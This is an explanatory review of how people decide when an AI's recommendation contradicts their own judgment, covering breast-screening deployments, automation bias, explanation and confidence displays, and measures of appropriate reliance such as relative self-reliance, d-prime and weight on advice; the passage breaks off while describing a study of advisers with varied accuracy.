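# Explanations and confidence displays when AI recommendations disagree with a human decision-maker

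## The problem: a person decides, an AI advises, and they disagree

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer model proposes an answer and a person makes the final decision. Doctors work this way with software that reads scans, judges with estimates of whether a defendant will reoffend, and airport staff with programs that pick out suspicious luggage. The person stays in charge partly because law or ethics rules out full automation, and partly because people and models make different mistakes, so each might catch some of the other's. When the two disagree, the person must either give up their own judgment or overrule the software, usually without knowing which of them is right. The interface can influence that choice by showing how likely the model's answer is to be right, giving reasons for it, or making the person stop and think before accepting it.

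### One mammogram, four outcomes

Between July 2021 and February 2023, radiologists at 12 sites in Germany's breast screening programme could read mammograms with software that included a "safety net". The radiologist read the images first. If the radiologist judged them unsuspicious but the model rated them highly suspicious, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious region. The radiologist then had to accept or reject the alert.

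| | The woman has cancer (the AI is right) | The woman has no cancer (the AI is wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist switches to the AI's answer | Doctors look again and can find the cancer | A healthy woman's case goes to further review, perhaps to further tests |
| The radiologist keeps the original answer | Screening misses the cancer | The woman rightly hears that all is clear |

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), the alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses. In the other 1,156 cases they kept their own reading. At publication, no one knew whether they were right to do so, because a missed cancer may take two or three years to come to light. The study could therefore fill in only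 the top row of the table.

A British study could count how often people were right to overrule an AI and how often they were wrong to, because it used old mammograms from women whose later history was on record. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) replaced the second of the two people who normally read each mammogram with an AI, and had pairs of human readers settle the cases that needed arbitration. The pairs overruled the AI in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases where it had called for the recall of a woman without cancer. They also overruled it in 93 cases where it had been right. Eighty of those were cancers originally found only between screenings or at the next round, so they were hard to see. Overruling the AI would therefore have spared many healthy women a recall, but some other women would have missed an earlier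 diagnosis.

### The basic terms

A recommendation is the answer an AI proposes to the person who decides. In a disagreement case, the person's own answer differs from the recommendation, and they can switch to the AI's answer or keep their own. Overreliance means following a recommendation that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. If only two answers are possible, rejecting a wrong recommendation leaves the correct one. If there are more, a doctor, for example, may rightly reject a diagnosis of flu but settle on another wrong diagnosis. Error recovery is a stricter standard that requires the person to reject the wrong recommendation and give the correct answer.

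All of these terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. A customer may distrust a bank adviser and still follow the advice because it seems the best option available. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how researchers measure trust and reliance, and warns against using either trust or agreement as a stand-in for appropriate reliance. Someone who accepts everything a very accurate system proposes will score high on both without telling good recommendations from bad ones.

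Whether reliance on AI advice counts as "appropriate" depends on how the decision turned out. A radiologist who follows a wrong alert that nobody could have distinguished from a right one is therefore overreliant by this definition, but has not done anything unreasonable. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) separates AI errors that follow a recognisable pattern from errors that are random. Judging the advice case by case helps only when some errors have a pattern that a person can spot. If every error were random, the person would do best by always following the AI if it is right more often than they are, and never following it if it is not.

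Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did considerably better than people without it (a standardised difference of 0.64), but on average somewhat worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.23). The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. In one set of experiments that the paper discusses, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%, but together they reached only 69%, worse than the AI alone. On bird photographs the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

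A person and an AI can perform better together than either does alone, which is called complementary performance, because they fail on different cases. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups outperformed both doctors and AI systems because human and AI errors tended to cancel out. Pooling answers avoids the need to decide whom to believe, but a single person facing a single recommendation has to make that decision.

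### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over one's own judgment, even when better information contradicts the recommendation. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation and later in clinical software. Automation bias is one explanation for overreliance, which is the observable behaviour.

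*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies and describes two kinds of error that automation bias produces. In an error of commission, the person acts on a wrong recommendation without checking it against other information. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the system gave no warning. The German software could also lead to omissions, because it tagged more than half of all mammograms as normal. Radiologists using it nevertheless found 20 cancers among the images tagged normal. If they had relied on the tag alone, they would have missed those cancers, and the records would have shown no disagreement.

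*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* gives an example of commission. Nine doctors read brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which pointed to aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers rated the falsely marked scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Nine readers are too few to show much about the size of the effect in general, but its direction is clear for the least experienced. Romeo and Conti connect the bias with mental effort, saying that people are more likely to leave a recommendation unchecked when it is harder to verify or when they are more overloaded.

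Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount advice because it comes from a machine. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that underreliance has become the larger problem. AI systems now outperform experts at a number of tasks, but the people who oversee them want to contribute something, so they overrule recommendations they should have accepted. The argument holds where the AI outperforms people, as with the hotel reviews, but not for the bird photographs. A designer has to count both overreliance and underreliance errors to know which is more common in a given workplace, and a display that reduces one may well increase the other.

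### What an interface can add to a recommendation

Suppose a program reads a patient's notes and suggests a diagnosis of flu. Without an explanation or a confidence level, the suggestion gives the doctor no reason to trust it beyond the program's reputation.

A confidence display adds a number or phrase showing how likely the answer is to be right, such as "flu, 80%" or "flu, fairly certain". Its value depends on calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. About four in five patients for whom the program displays "flu, 80%" should have flu.

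A feature-attribution explanation shows which parts of the input most influenced the answer. For the flu patient, it might list sneezing and headache as counting towards flu and the absence of fatigue as counting against it. On a scan it would be a coloured overlay, and in a text, highlighted words. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely known method for producing such displays, along with this flu example. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, each with some parts left out, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a simple weighted sum of a few features to the results, giving most influence to the copies that resemble the original case. The user sees the weights in that sum. They approximate how the model behaves on cases similar to this one, and the approximation can be poor if that behaviour is complicated.

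Other explanations work by comparison. A worked example shows earlier patients with similar notes and their confirmed diagnoses. A counterfactual describes a change that would have altered the answer. For example, without the headache, the program would have proposed a cold.

A rationale is an explanation in ordinary prose, written by a language model or an expert, for example "Sneezing together with headache suggests flu, although the patient reports no fatigue." Prose can express things that highlighting cannot, such as a contradiction between two statements. But people tend to believe a long, plausible-sounding explanation without examining its accuracy or logic, according to earlier work summarised in *Adjust for Trust* (2025).

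The form of an explanation can affect how people use an AI's advice. In an experiment reported in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw examples followed correct recommendations more often than those who saw only feature-based explanations. But they were less likely than participants who saw no explanation to keep their own answer when it was right.

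### The original hope for explanations

The argument for explanations in decision support is that people could recognize a bad recommendation by seeing the bad reasons behind it. A doctor who knows a good deal about flu would notice if the program's list of influential symptoms included something irrelevant, and would discount the answer. If the list looked sensible, the doctor could accept the answer with more confidence.

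Ribeiro and colleagues supported this with an experiment on a deliberately defective image classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. At first, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned the snow as something it might be using. After the students saw explanations that highlighted the parts of each picture behind the prediction, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

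This result was encouraging, but the students' task differed from the radiologist's. They were judging a whole model at leisure, they knew what this sort of defect looks like, and anyone who saw the highlighting could see it. Someone deciding a single case has only the explanation for that case, which may look reasonable even when the AI's answer is wrong.

Later experiments cast doubt on this hope. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, neither explanations nor confidence displays significantly changed how well the person and AI performed together. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reported that prose explanations raised appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but with no sign that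 they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

An AI can also give a bad reason for a good recommendation. Warren and colleagues knew where the tumour was for 84 of the 93 cancers that the British readers wrongly dismissed. In 36 of these 84, the AI had marked the wrong place. Explanations are supposed to let readers check a recommendation, but a reader who checked the marked region in one of these cases and found nothing there would have missed a cancer as a result.

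### Why disagreement cases matter most

A display can make a difference on the questions where the person and the AI disagree. Suppose they each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and each get 80 right. Both are right on 68 questions and both are wrong on 8. They disagree on the other 24, and each is right on 12 of those. The person would score 80 by always keeping their own answer or by always switching to the AI's. Choosing correctly in all 24 disagreements would raise the score by 12 points, to 92.

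When the person and the AI agree, a display can seldom change the decision. An explanation could reveal that both are wrong, but people have little reason to look for that. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning. Agreement also makes reliance hard to measure, because nobody can tell whether a person who gives the same answer before and after seeing the recommendation relied on the AI or on themselves. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out of their measure for that reason. An experimenter can identify disagreements only by knowing what the person would have answered alone, and the surest way to find out is to ask before showing the recommendation.

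### The choices a designer faces

The designer of such an interface first has to decide how to measure whether it works. Agreement, trust and even overall accuracy can rise while people get no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. The designer then has to decide whether to show the recommendation immediately, which is quicker, or only after the person has committed to an answer, as the German screening software does.

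Another choice is what to show with the recommendation, whether a confidence display, one of the forms of explanation, or the case against it. The last choice is what to demand of the person. This can be as little as a click or as much as cognitive forcing, a step at the moment of decision that interrupts quick acceptance and requires thought. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance in a similar way, into those that help people understand the AI and its reliability and those that get them to consider the evidence themselves. Demands on the person take time. Radiologists in the German study spent a median of 99 seconds on a mammogram with a safety-net alert, against 30 seconds on one for which the software gave no assessment, though some of that difference may be because the mammograms with alerts were harder to read.

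## Measuring whether people follow the AI when they should

Psychologists who study human advisers developed the practice of asking people for an answer before they see any advice and again afterwards. Schemmer and colleagues adapted this procedure to AI recommendations.

### Two answers to every case

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose cases with known correct answers, including some that the AI gets wrong.
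2. Show the person a case without the recommendation, and record their answer.
3. Show the recommendation, along with any confidence display or explanation under test.
4. Let the person reconsider, and record the final answer.
5. Set aside the cases in which the first answer matched the recommendation, and sort the rest by who was right and whether the person switched.

With only two possible answers, the disagreement cases fall into the same four outcomes as the mammogram alerts. Schemmer and colleagues summarise them in two rates:

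*Relative AI reliance* = switches to a right recommendation ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

*Relative self-reliance* = right answers kept ÷ all cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Someone who always chose correctly would score 100% on both rates. Someone who switched to the AI's recommendation every time would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so neither rate means much alone.

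Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's recommendation, and the other half also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without the highlighting and 38.9% with it. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without it and 69.5% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. These participants were mostly too reluctant to switch, and the highlighting reduced that reluctance with little apparent loss of self-reliance.

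The two rates leave some cases out when there are more than two possible answers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) used them with 46 people who had to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart. Suppose a patient has a cold, the person says influenza and the AI says dengue. Neither keeping the first answer nor switching to the AI's gives the right answer, so the case counts towards neither rate. Only error recovery would help this patient, so a study of such a task should report it separately.

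### Numerical estimates and plain agreement

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the AI. Weight on advice measures how far they move:

*Weight on advice* = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |AI's estimate − first estimate|

(The fraction is upside down in the appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis.) Someone who values a house at $300,000, sees an AI estimate of $400,000 and settles on $325,000 has a weight on advice of 0.25. Moving to $275,000, away from the AI's estimate, would also give 0.25, because the formula measures the size of the change but not its direction. The weight is undefined if the first estimate equals the AI's. It also doesn't depend on the house's actual value, so an experimenter has to check separately whether the final estimates were closer to that value than the first ones.

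Plain agreement is the share of final answers that match the recommendation. It is easy to collect from a system already in use because it doesn't require people to answer before they see the recommendation. But it includes cases in which the person would have given the same answer anyway, and it doesn't distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones. The switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the recommendation, solves only the first problem.

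### A worked example

Suppose people answer 200 yes-or-no questions with an AI's help. The person and the AI are both right on 120 questions, only the AI is right on 40, only the person is right on 20, and neither is right on 20. The person alone would score 70% and the AI alone 80%. They disagree on the 60 questions where only one of them is right. One group sees only the AI's recommendations, and another also sees explanations. Everyone in both groups keeps their answer when the AI agrees with it.

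| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when only the AI is right (40 cases) | 24 (60%) | 32 (80%) |
| Switches when only the person is right (20 cases) | 8 (40%) | 14 (70%) |
| Final answers that match the recommendation | 172 (86%) | 186 (93%) |
| Final answers that are right | 156 (78%) | 158 (79%) |

The explanations raised accuracy slightly and agreement with the AI much more. They increased switching to the AI's recommendation by 20 percentage points when the AI was right and by 30 points when it was wrong. Accuracy rose only because the AI was right in two-thirds of the disagreements, which resulted in eight more correct switches and six more wrong ones. Even with the explanations, people would have scored higher by accepting every recommendation.

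If the 40 and the 20 were exchanged, the person would usually be right in a disagreement. If people switched at the same rates as before, the group without explanations would still score 78%, but the group with explanations would score only 74%. A display that passes a test with a strong AI could therefore do harm with a weaker one, or with users who know the task better.

### Willingness to accept and ability to tell

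The explanations in this example made people more willing to accept recommendations, and did not make them better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise, measures the two separately. Applied to AI recommendations, a hit is a switch to a right recommendation and a false alarm is a switch to a wrong one. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

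d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. The first quantity, d-prime, measures how well a person distinguishes correct AI recommendations from incorrect ones, and is zero for someone who switches equally often whether the AI is right or wrong. The second, the criterion, measures reluctance to switch, and is negative for someone who switches readily.

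Without explanations, d-prime is 0.25 − (−0.25), or about 0.51 using unrounded values, and the criterion is 0. With explanations, d-prime falls to 0.84 − 0.52, or 0.32, and the criterion drops to −0.68.

The best criterion depends on how often the AI is right in a disagreement and how bad each kind of mistake is. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best criterion in the related task of checking AI-written work for errors, and describes overreliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes. The same reasoning applies to switching to the AI's answer. If both mistakes are equally bad, people in the original example should keep their own answer only when the evidence is more than twice as typical of a wrong recommendation as of a right one. After the exchange, they should switch only when the evidence is more than twice as typical of a right recommendation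 as of a wrong one.

But d-prime limits how much adjusting the criterion can help. Under the theory's usual assumption of two normal curves of equal width, someone with a d-prime of 0.51 and the best possible criterion would score just over 80% in the original example, barely more than the AI alone. With a d-prime of 1.5, they could reach about 84%.

Estimating these quantities takes a lot of data. If the 60 disagreements all came from one person, each d-prime would have a standard error of about 0.35, and the fall from 0.51 to 0.32 could easily be due to chance. A rate of 0% or 100%, which is common when people see few wrong recommendations, makes d-prime infinite. A common correction adds half a case to the count and one to the total, so 20 switches out of 20 become 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%.

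*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied signal detection to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks ranging from skin cancer to deepfakes. On average, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it disagreed and was wrong. These averages correspond to a d-prime of roughly 0.43 and a criterion of 0.63, which means that people were weak at telling right AI advice from wrong and strongly reluctant to switch.

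Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which a second person, who has not seen the recommendation, settles each disagreement. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, but rejected it in only 47% of those where it was wrong. By my calculation, which counts only right and wrong switches, this procedure was hardly better at separating right recommendations from wrong ones.

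The procedure still raised accuracy by an average of 4.45 percentage points, because the AI was right in 77% of all cases and the second person sided with it more often.

Published figures for d-prime are comparable only if a hit means the same thing in each study. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of words contained a given theme, and counted a hit when someone spotted a theme that was there. Recommendations led people to say yes on less evidence, and adding explanations lowered the threshold further. Neither accuracy nor d-prime differed significantly between the groups. Their criterion measures how much evidence people needed to say the theme was present, not how readily they switched to the AI's answer.

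Some experiments report appropriate reliance as a single percentage, which rises whenever people accept more recommendations from an AI that is usually right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reported a small gain with explanations, but people were no better at detecting errors. They rejected wrong recommendations 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them.

### How reliance limits accuracy

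Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out the range of accuracy possible when people follow a given share of recommendations in a yes-or-no task. Their approach doesn't require people to answer before seeing the recommendation. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time and a person follows 70% of its recommendations. If the person rejects exactly the wrong ones, all the final answers are right. If every rejected recommendation is right, accuracy falls to 40%. Someone who rejects 30% at random will be right 58% of the time on average. In general, if A is the share of recommendations followed and P is the AI's accuracy, final accuracy must lie between |A + P − 100%| and 100% − |A − P|.

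Schoeffer and colleagues call the share of recommendations a person follows the quantity of reliance. The quality of reliance is where the person's final accuracy falls within the possible range, with 0 as the lowest possible accuracy and 1 as the highest. Different combinations of quantity and quality can produce the same accuracy. With the AI that is right 70% of the time, one person could score 60% by following only 30% of its recommendations, all of them correct. Another could score 60% by following 90% and rejecting only correct ones. The first person needs encouragement to accept more recommendations, while the second needs help spotting errors.

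People who reject too many recommendations cannot achieve complementary performance. If an AI is right 90% of the time, anyone who follows fewer than 80% of its recommendations is certain to do worse than the AI alone. Someone who follows more than that can beat the AI, sometimes by luck. If seven out of ten recommendations are right, a person who rejects three at random has an 18% chance of outscoring the AI. With 100 recommendations from an AI that is right 60% of the time, a person who rejects five at random has a 31% chance. A small study in which people narrowly outperform the AI is therefore weak evidence that they can recognise its errors.

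Schoeffer and colleagues also applied this framework to published results. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, people followed about 86% of the recommendations of an AI that was right about 67% of the time, and their final decisions were right 61.5% of the time. If they had rejected the same number of recommendations at random, they would have been right about 62.5% of the time.

In the 200-question example, the quality of reliance is 0.43 both with and without explanations, even though d-prime falls. When people follow more recommendations than the AI gets right, this measure equals the share of their rejections that are justified, which is 12 out of 28 in one group and 6 out of 14 in the other. Researchers who report only one measure of quality may therefore miss a change that another would show.

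### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people switch to the AI's recommendation from which cases they switch on. This distinction resolves an apparent contradiction that experiments often produce. People with an AI do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they relied on it too little, but most of their losses come from accepting wrong recommendations, which suggests that they relied on it too much.

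This approach compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's recommendation, and chooses between the two answers. The baseline is the higher of the scores from always keeping the first answer and always following the recommendation, which is 80% in the example. The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score when choosing case by case. It can be at most 90% in the example because both answers are wrong on 20 questions. A second benchmark has the ideal decision-maker switch to the recommendation exactly as often as people did, but on the cases where switching helps most.

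Without explanations, people switched 32 times. An ideal decision-maker who also switched 32 times, always where the AI was right, would score 86%. The four points between 90% and 86% are the reliance loss, which comes from switching too little or too much. The eight points between 86% and the actual 78% are the discrimination loss, which comes from switching on the wrong cases. With explanations, people switched 46 times. An ideal decision-maker switching 46 times would score 87%, and the reliance and discrimination losses are three and eight points. The entire gain came from people switching closer to the ideal 40 times. After the exchange, the ideal number of switches is 20, and the reliance loss with explanations grows to 12 points.

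Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between baseline and benchmark to compare tasks with different room for improvement. The benchmark is difficult to estimate. The 90% figure is correct only if something in each case reveals whether the AI is wrong, and it is too high if some of the AI's errors are random. They therefore calculate an upper bound by treating every observed case as fully predictable, and a lower bound by grouping similar cases and letting the ideal decision-maker know only what is typical of each group.

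They applied the framework to three earlier experiments. In the law-school test questions used by Bansal and colleagues, people switched to the AI's answer more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance only a little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. A general warning to trust the AI less would have helped little, whereas information about when it fails might have helped more. In a hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker could have gained almost nothing from their answers. That experiment had little chance of finding complementary performance under any display. A designer can check for this problem with pilot data before running a full study.

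The framework assumes a choice between two answers, so it does not suit numerical estimates. Guo and colleagues also expect that a remedy for one kind of loss will usually affect the other.

### When nobody records a first answer

Many workplaces show people the AI's recommendation before they decide, and record only the final decision. In the example without explanations, such records would show that people followed 28 wrong recommendations, but not that they would have made the same mistake alone in 20 of those cases and been right without the AI in the other eight.

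This affects any reported rate of overreliance. Dividing all 28 cases by the AI's 40 wrong recommendations gives 70%. Counting only cases where the person was right at first gives 8 out of 20, or 40%. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides those eight by all 60 disagreements and gives 13%. All three rates describe the same people, so a reader comparing two studies has to check which denominator each study used.

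A separate group that answers without the AI can show how hard each case is, but not what a particular person would have answered alone. Asking everyone for a first answer before they see the AI's recommendation shows this, but Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their first guess.

Most researchers in this area accept that drawback. Of the 22 experimental papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for a first answer in at least one experiment. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 overreliance and only eight underreliance. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance. They excluded papers that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so studies in the wider literature probably measure appropriate reliance less often than these figures suggest. Twenty papers used lay participants, and seven used simulated AI systems.

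### Why trust ratings are a poor substitute

Questionnaires are easier to run than these measurements, but they can miss changes in how people use recommendations. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to rate statements such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy" on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 4.45 without highlighting and 4.40 with it, even though participants who saw the highlighting switched to correct recommendations considerably more often.

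In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI more also followed its recommendations more often (a correlation of 0.43), but these self-ratings accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they did so. People who used the AI's explanations in their decisions gave higher ratings, while those who used the underlying evidence gave lower ones. A designer who chose the display with the highest ratings might therefore favour one that discourages people from checking the evidence.

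A single questionnaire rating of the whole AI system cannot show which recommendations a person would accept, even if it perfectly predicts how often that person accepts them. Two people who both rate the AI five out of seven may switch to its recommendations equally often, one mostly when the AI is right and the other mostly when it is wrong.

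## What people do when contradicted, and whether they should answer first

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) distinguishes five reactions to an AI's input. A person may reverse their view, hold it less firmly, leave it unchanged, move further from the AI's position or, if the AI agrees with them, hold their view more firmly. Counting only switched answers misses the changes in confidence, even though these can affect what people do. A doctor who keeps a diagnosis but now doubts it may ask a colleague or order another test.

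### Confidence after agreement and contradiction

In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) measured choices and confidence in an experiment on self-diagnosis. The 81 participants, most of them under 35, each read eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms. For each description, they chose among three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recommendation, with two or three sentences connecting it to the symptoms, and chose and rated their confidence again. The researchers had scripted the recommendations to agree with each participant in four cases and contradict them in the other four. Half the recommendations came in a human-like voice and half in a machine-like one, which made no detectable difference.

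| | Trials | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agreed | 324 | +0.96 |
| The AI disagreed and the person kept their answer | 176 | −0.36 |
| The AI disagreed and the person switched | 148 | +0.24 |

After a contradiction, people took an average of 6.0 seconds to choose again, compared with 2.7 seconds after agreement. The analysis did not treat any diagnosis as correct, so the experiment cannot show whether people switched too often or too rarely.

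Röthlingshöfer and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports one's existing beliefs. They argue that someone who was equally open to supporting and opposing evidence would lose about as much confidence after contradiction as they gain after agreement. But an unbiased person could produce part of the same pattern. Suppose a person gives their chosen diagnosis a 50% chance and the other two 25% each, and believes that the AI is right 60% of the time, with its errors split equally between the two wrong diagnoses. If the AI agrees with them, their confidence should rise to 75%. If it names one of the other diagnoses, their confidence in that diagnosis should rise to 50% and their confidence in their own should fall to 33%. They should therefore switch to the AI's diagnosis and be as confident in it as they were in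 their original choice.

The results for people who kept their answers fit the bias account better. Someone who starts out 70% confident in their answer, with 15% on each of two alternatives, should keep that answer after a contradiction but become only 54% confident in it. Agreement should raise their confidence to 88%, a gain only slightly larger than that loss. In the experiment, people who kept their answers lost little more than a third as much confidence as others gained from agreement. Even this comparison is imperfect, because people whose confidence dropped a long way would often have switched answers and so been excluded from the group.

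People become more confident when an AI agrees with them, which is a risk when both are wrong. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour in a sample. When the AI's estimate repeated a pathologist's error, it reinforced that error.

Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School also found that people can keep an answer but become less sure of it. Their experiment, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026, had 440 participants. According to Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, each participant talked briefly with another player, decided how much money to give them, and predicted how much the other player had given. Participants rated their confidence and then saw an estimate labelled as coming from an AI, which the researchers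 had set above or below the prediction. Confidence fell afterwards, and it fell further among people who rejected the estimate. The experiment had no group without advice, so some of the fall could have come from having to think about the prediction again.

Soleimanof and Neufeld also found that, among people whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the estimate, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. The gap was smaller among people whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Low confidence is a good reason to take advice only if a person tends to be less confident when they are wrong.

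### Wrong advice in place of "I don't know"

Participants in both experiments had to give an answer, but in many real decisions people can also say they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to do so. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let everyone decline to answer. They chose details that their AI almost always got wrong, and only some participants could consult it.

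In the experiment with the largest effect, people declined 44% of the time without the AI and 3% of the time with it. Across the groups who earned nothing for accuracy, the AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

The drop in accuracy depends on the choice of questions. The AI was nearly always wrong on these, and participants had no way of knowing that. If the AI had usually been correct, the same willingness to accept its answers would have raised accuracy. The disappearance of "I don't know" answers is the more general worry, although Marcoccia and colleagues have not tested whether it is as complete when the AI is usually right.

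Nobody who saw the advice had answered first, so the experiments don't show how often people disagreed with it. But comparing the groups gives a rough idea of what the wrong advice replaced. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically. When participants were not paid for accuracy, about 38% of responses were wrong in the group without advice and 92% in the group with it. About 34 points of that increase came from fewer "I don't know" responses and 20 from fewer correct answers. A measure of overreliance that counts only people who abandon a correct answer would miss most of this increase.

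Financial incentives helped a little. When participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer, those who were automatically shown advice declined 7% of the time instead of 1%, and their accuracy rose from 7% to 14%. In an earlier experiment where people could choose whether to consult the AI, the same incentives reduced requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six.

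### The extra weight people give their own view

This much deference is unusual in research on advice. Marcoccia and colleagues contrast it with a 2006 review by Bonaccio and Dalal, which reported that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate, a tendency psychologists call egocentric discounting.

Giving advice too little weight reduces accuracy more when the adviser is better. Suppose a person's estimates are typically off by 10 units, and the adviser's errors are independent of theirs. If the adviser is equally accurate, moving halfway to the adviser's estimate reduces the typical error to 7.1, and moving only a third of the way reduces it to 7.5, which is only slightly worse. If the adviser is typically off by only 5, moving 80% of the way is best and reduces the typical error to 4.5. Moving a third of the way leaves an error of 6.9, which is worse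 than the error of 5 the person would get by copying the adviser outright.

University of Milan-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* reports that people fell furthest short of the best possible performance when they had the best advisers, even after learning how good both they and the adviser were. One explanation is that people accept that an adviser knows more on average, but too often decide that the present case is an exception. If so, telling users the AI's overall accuracy will not be enough to correct underreliance.

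IÉSEG's *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?* reports three experiments in which people tended to dismiss a contradictory AI suggestion when events had gone as they expected, often assuming the AI was malfunctioning. An AI that detects something unusual in an apparently routine case may therefore have trouble persuading people.

These findings are compatible with the film experiments if people compare their confidence in the AI with their confidence in themselves, as *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) describes. Few people remember the colour of a cartoon turtle, so most participants had little to weigh against the AI's answer. They also hadn't committed to an answer first, whereas participants in studies of egocentric discounting usually do so before getting advice. Any figure for how much people defer to AI therefore depends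 partly on whether they answer before seeing the advice.

### Agreement and track record as reasons to trust

Lu and Yin found in 2021 that people who never learn the correct answers judge a model by how often it agrees with them. Agreement can be a good guide if the person is right more than half the time. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no and the person's errors are independent of the AI's. If the person is right 80% of the time, an AI that is right 90% of the time will agree with them on 74% of questions, and one that is right 60% of the time will agree on 56%. If the person is right half the time, every AI will agree with them on half the questions. If the person is right 40% of the time, the better AI will agree with them on 42% and the worse one on 48%, so the worse one will look more trustworthy. An AI that makes the same mistakes as its user will also look better than it is.

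In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what people learn from an adviser's record when how often it agrees with them is unrelated to its accuracy. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. On the first four, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong, but in every case it agreed with the participant on exactly two. On the fifth, it always disagreed.

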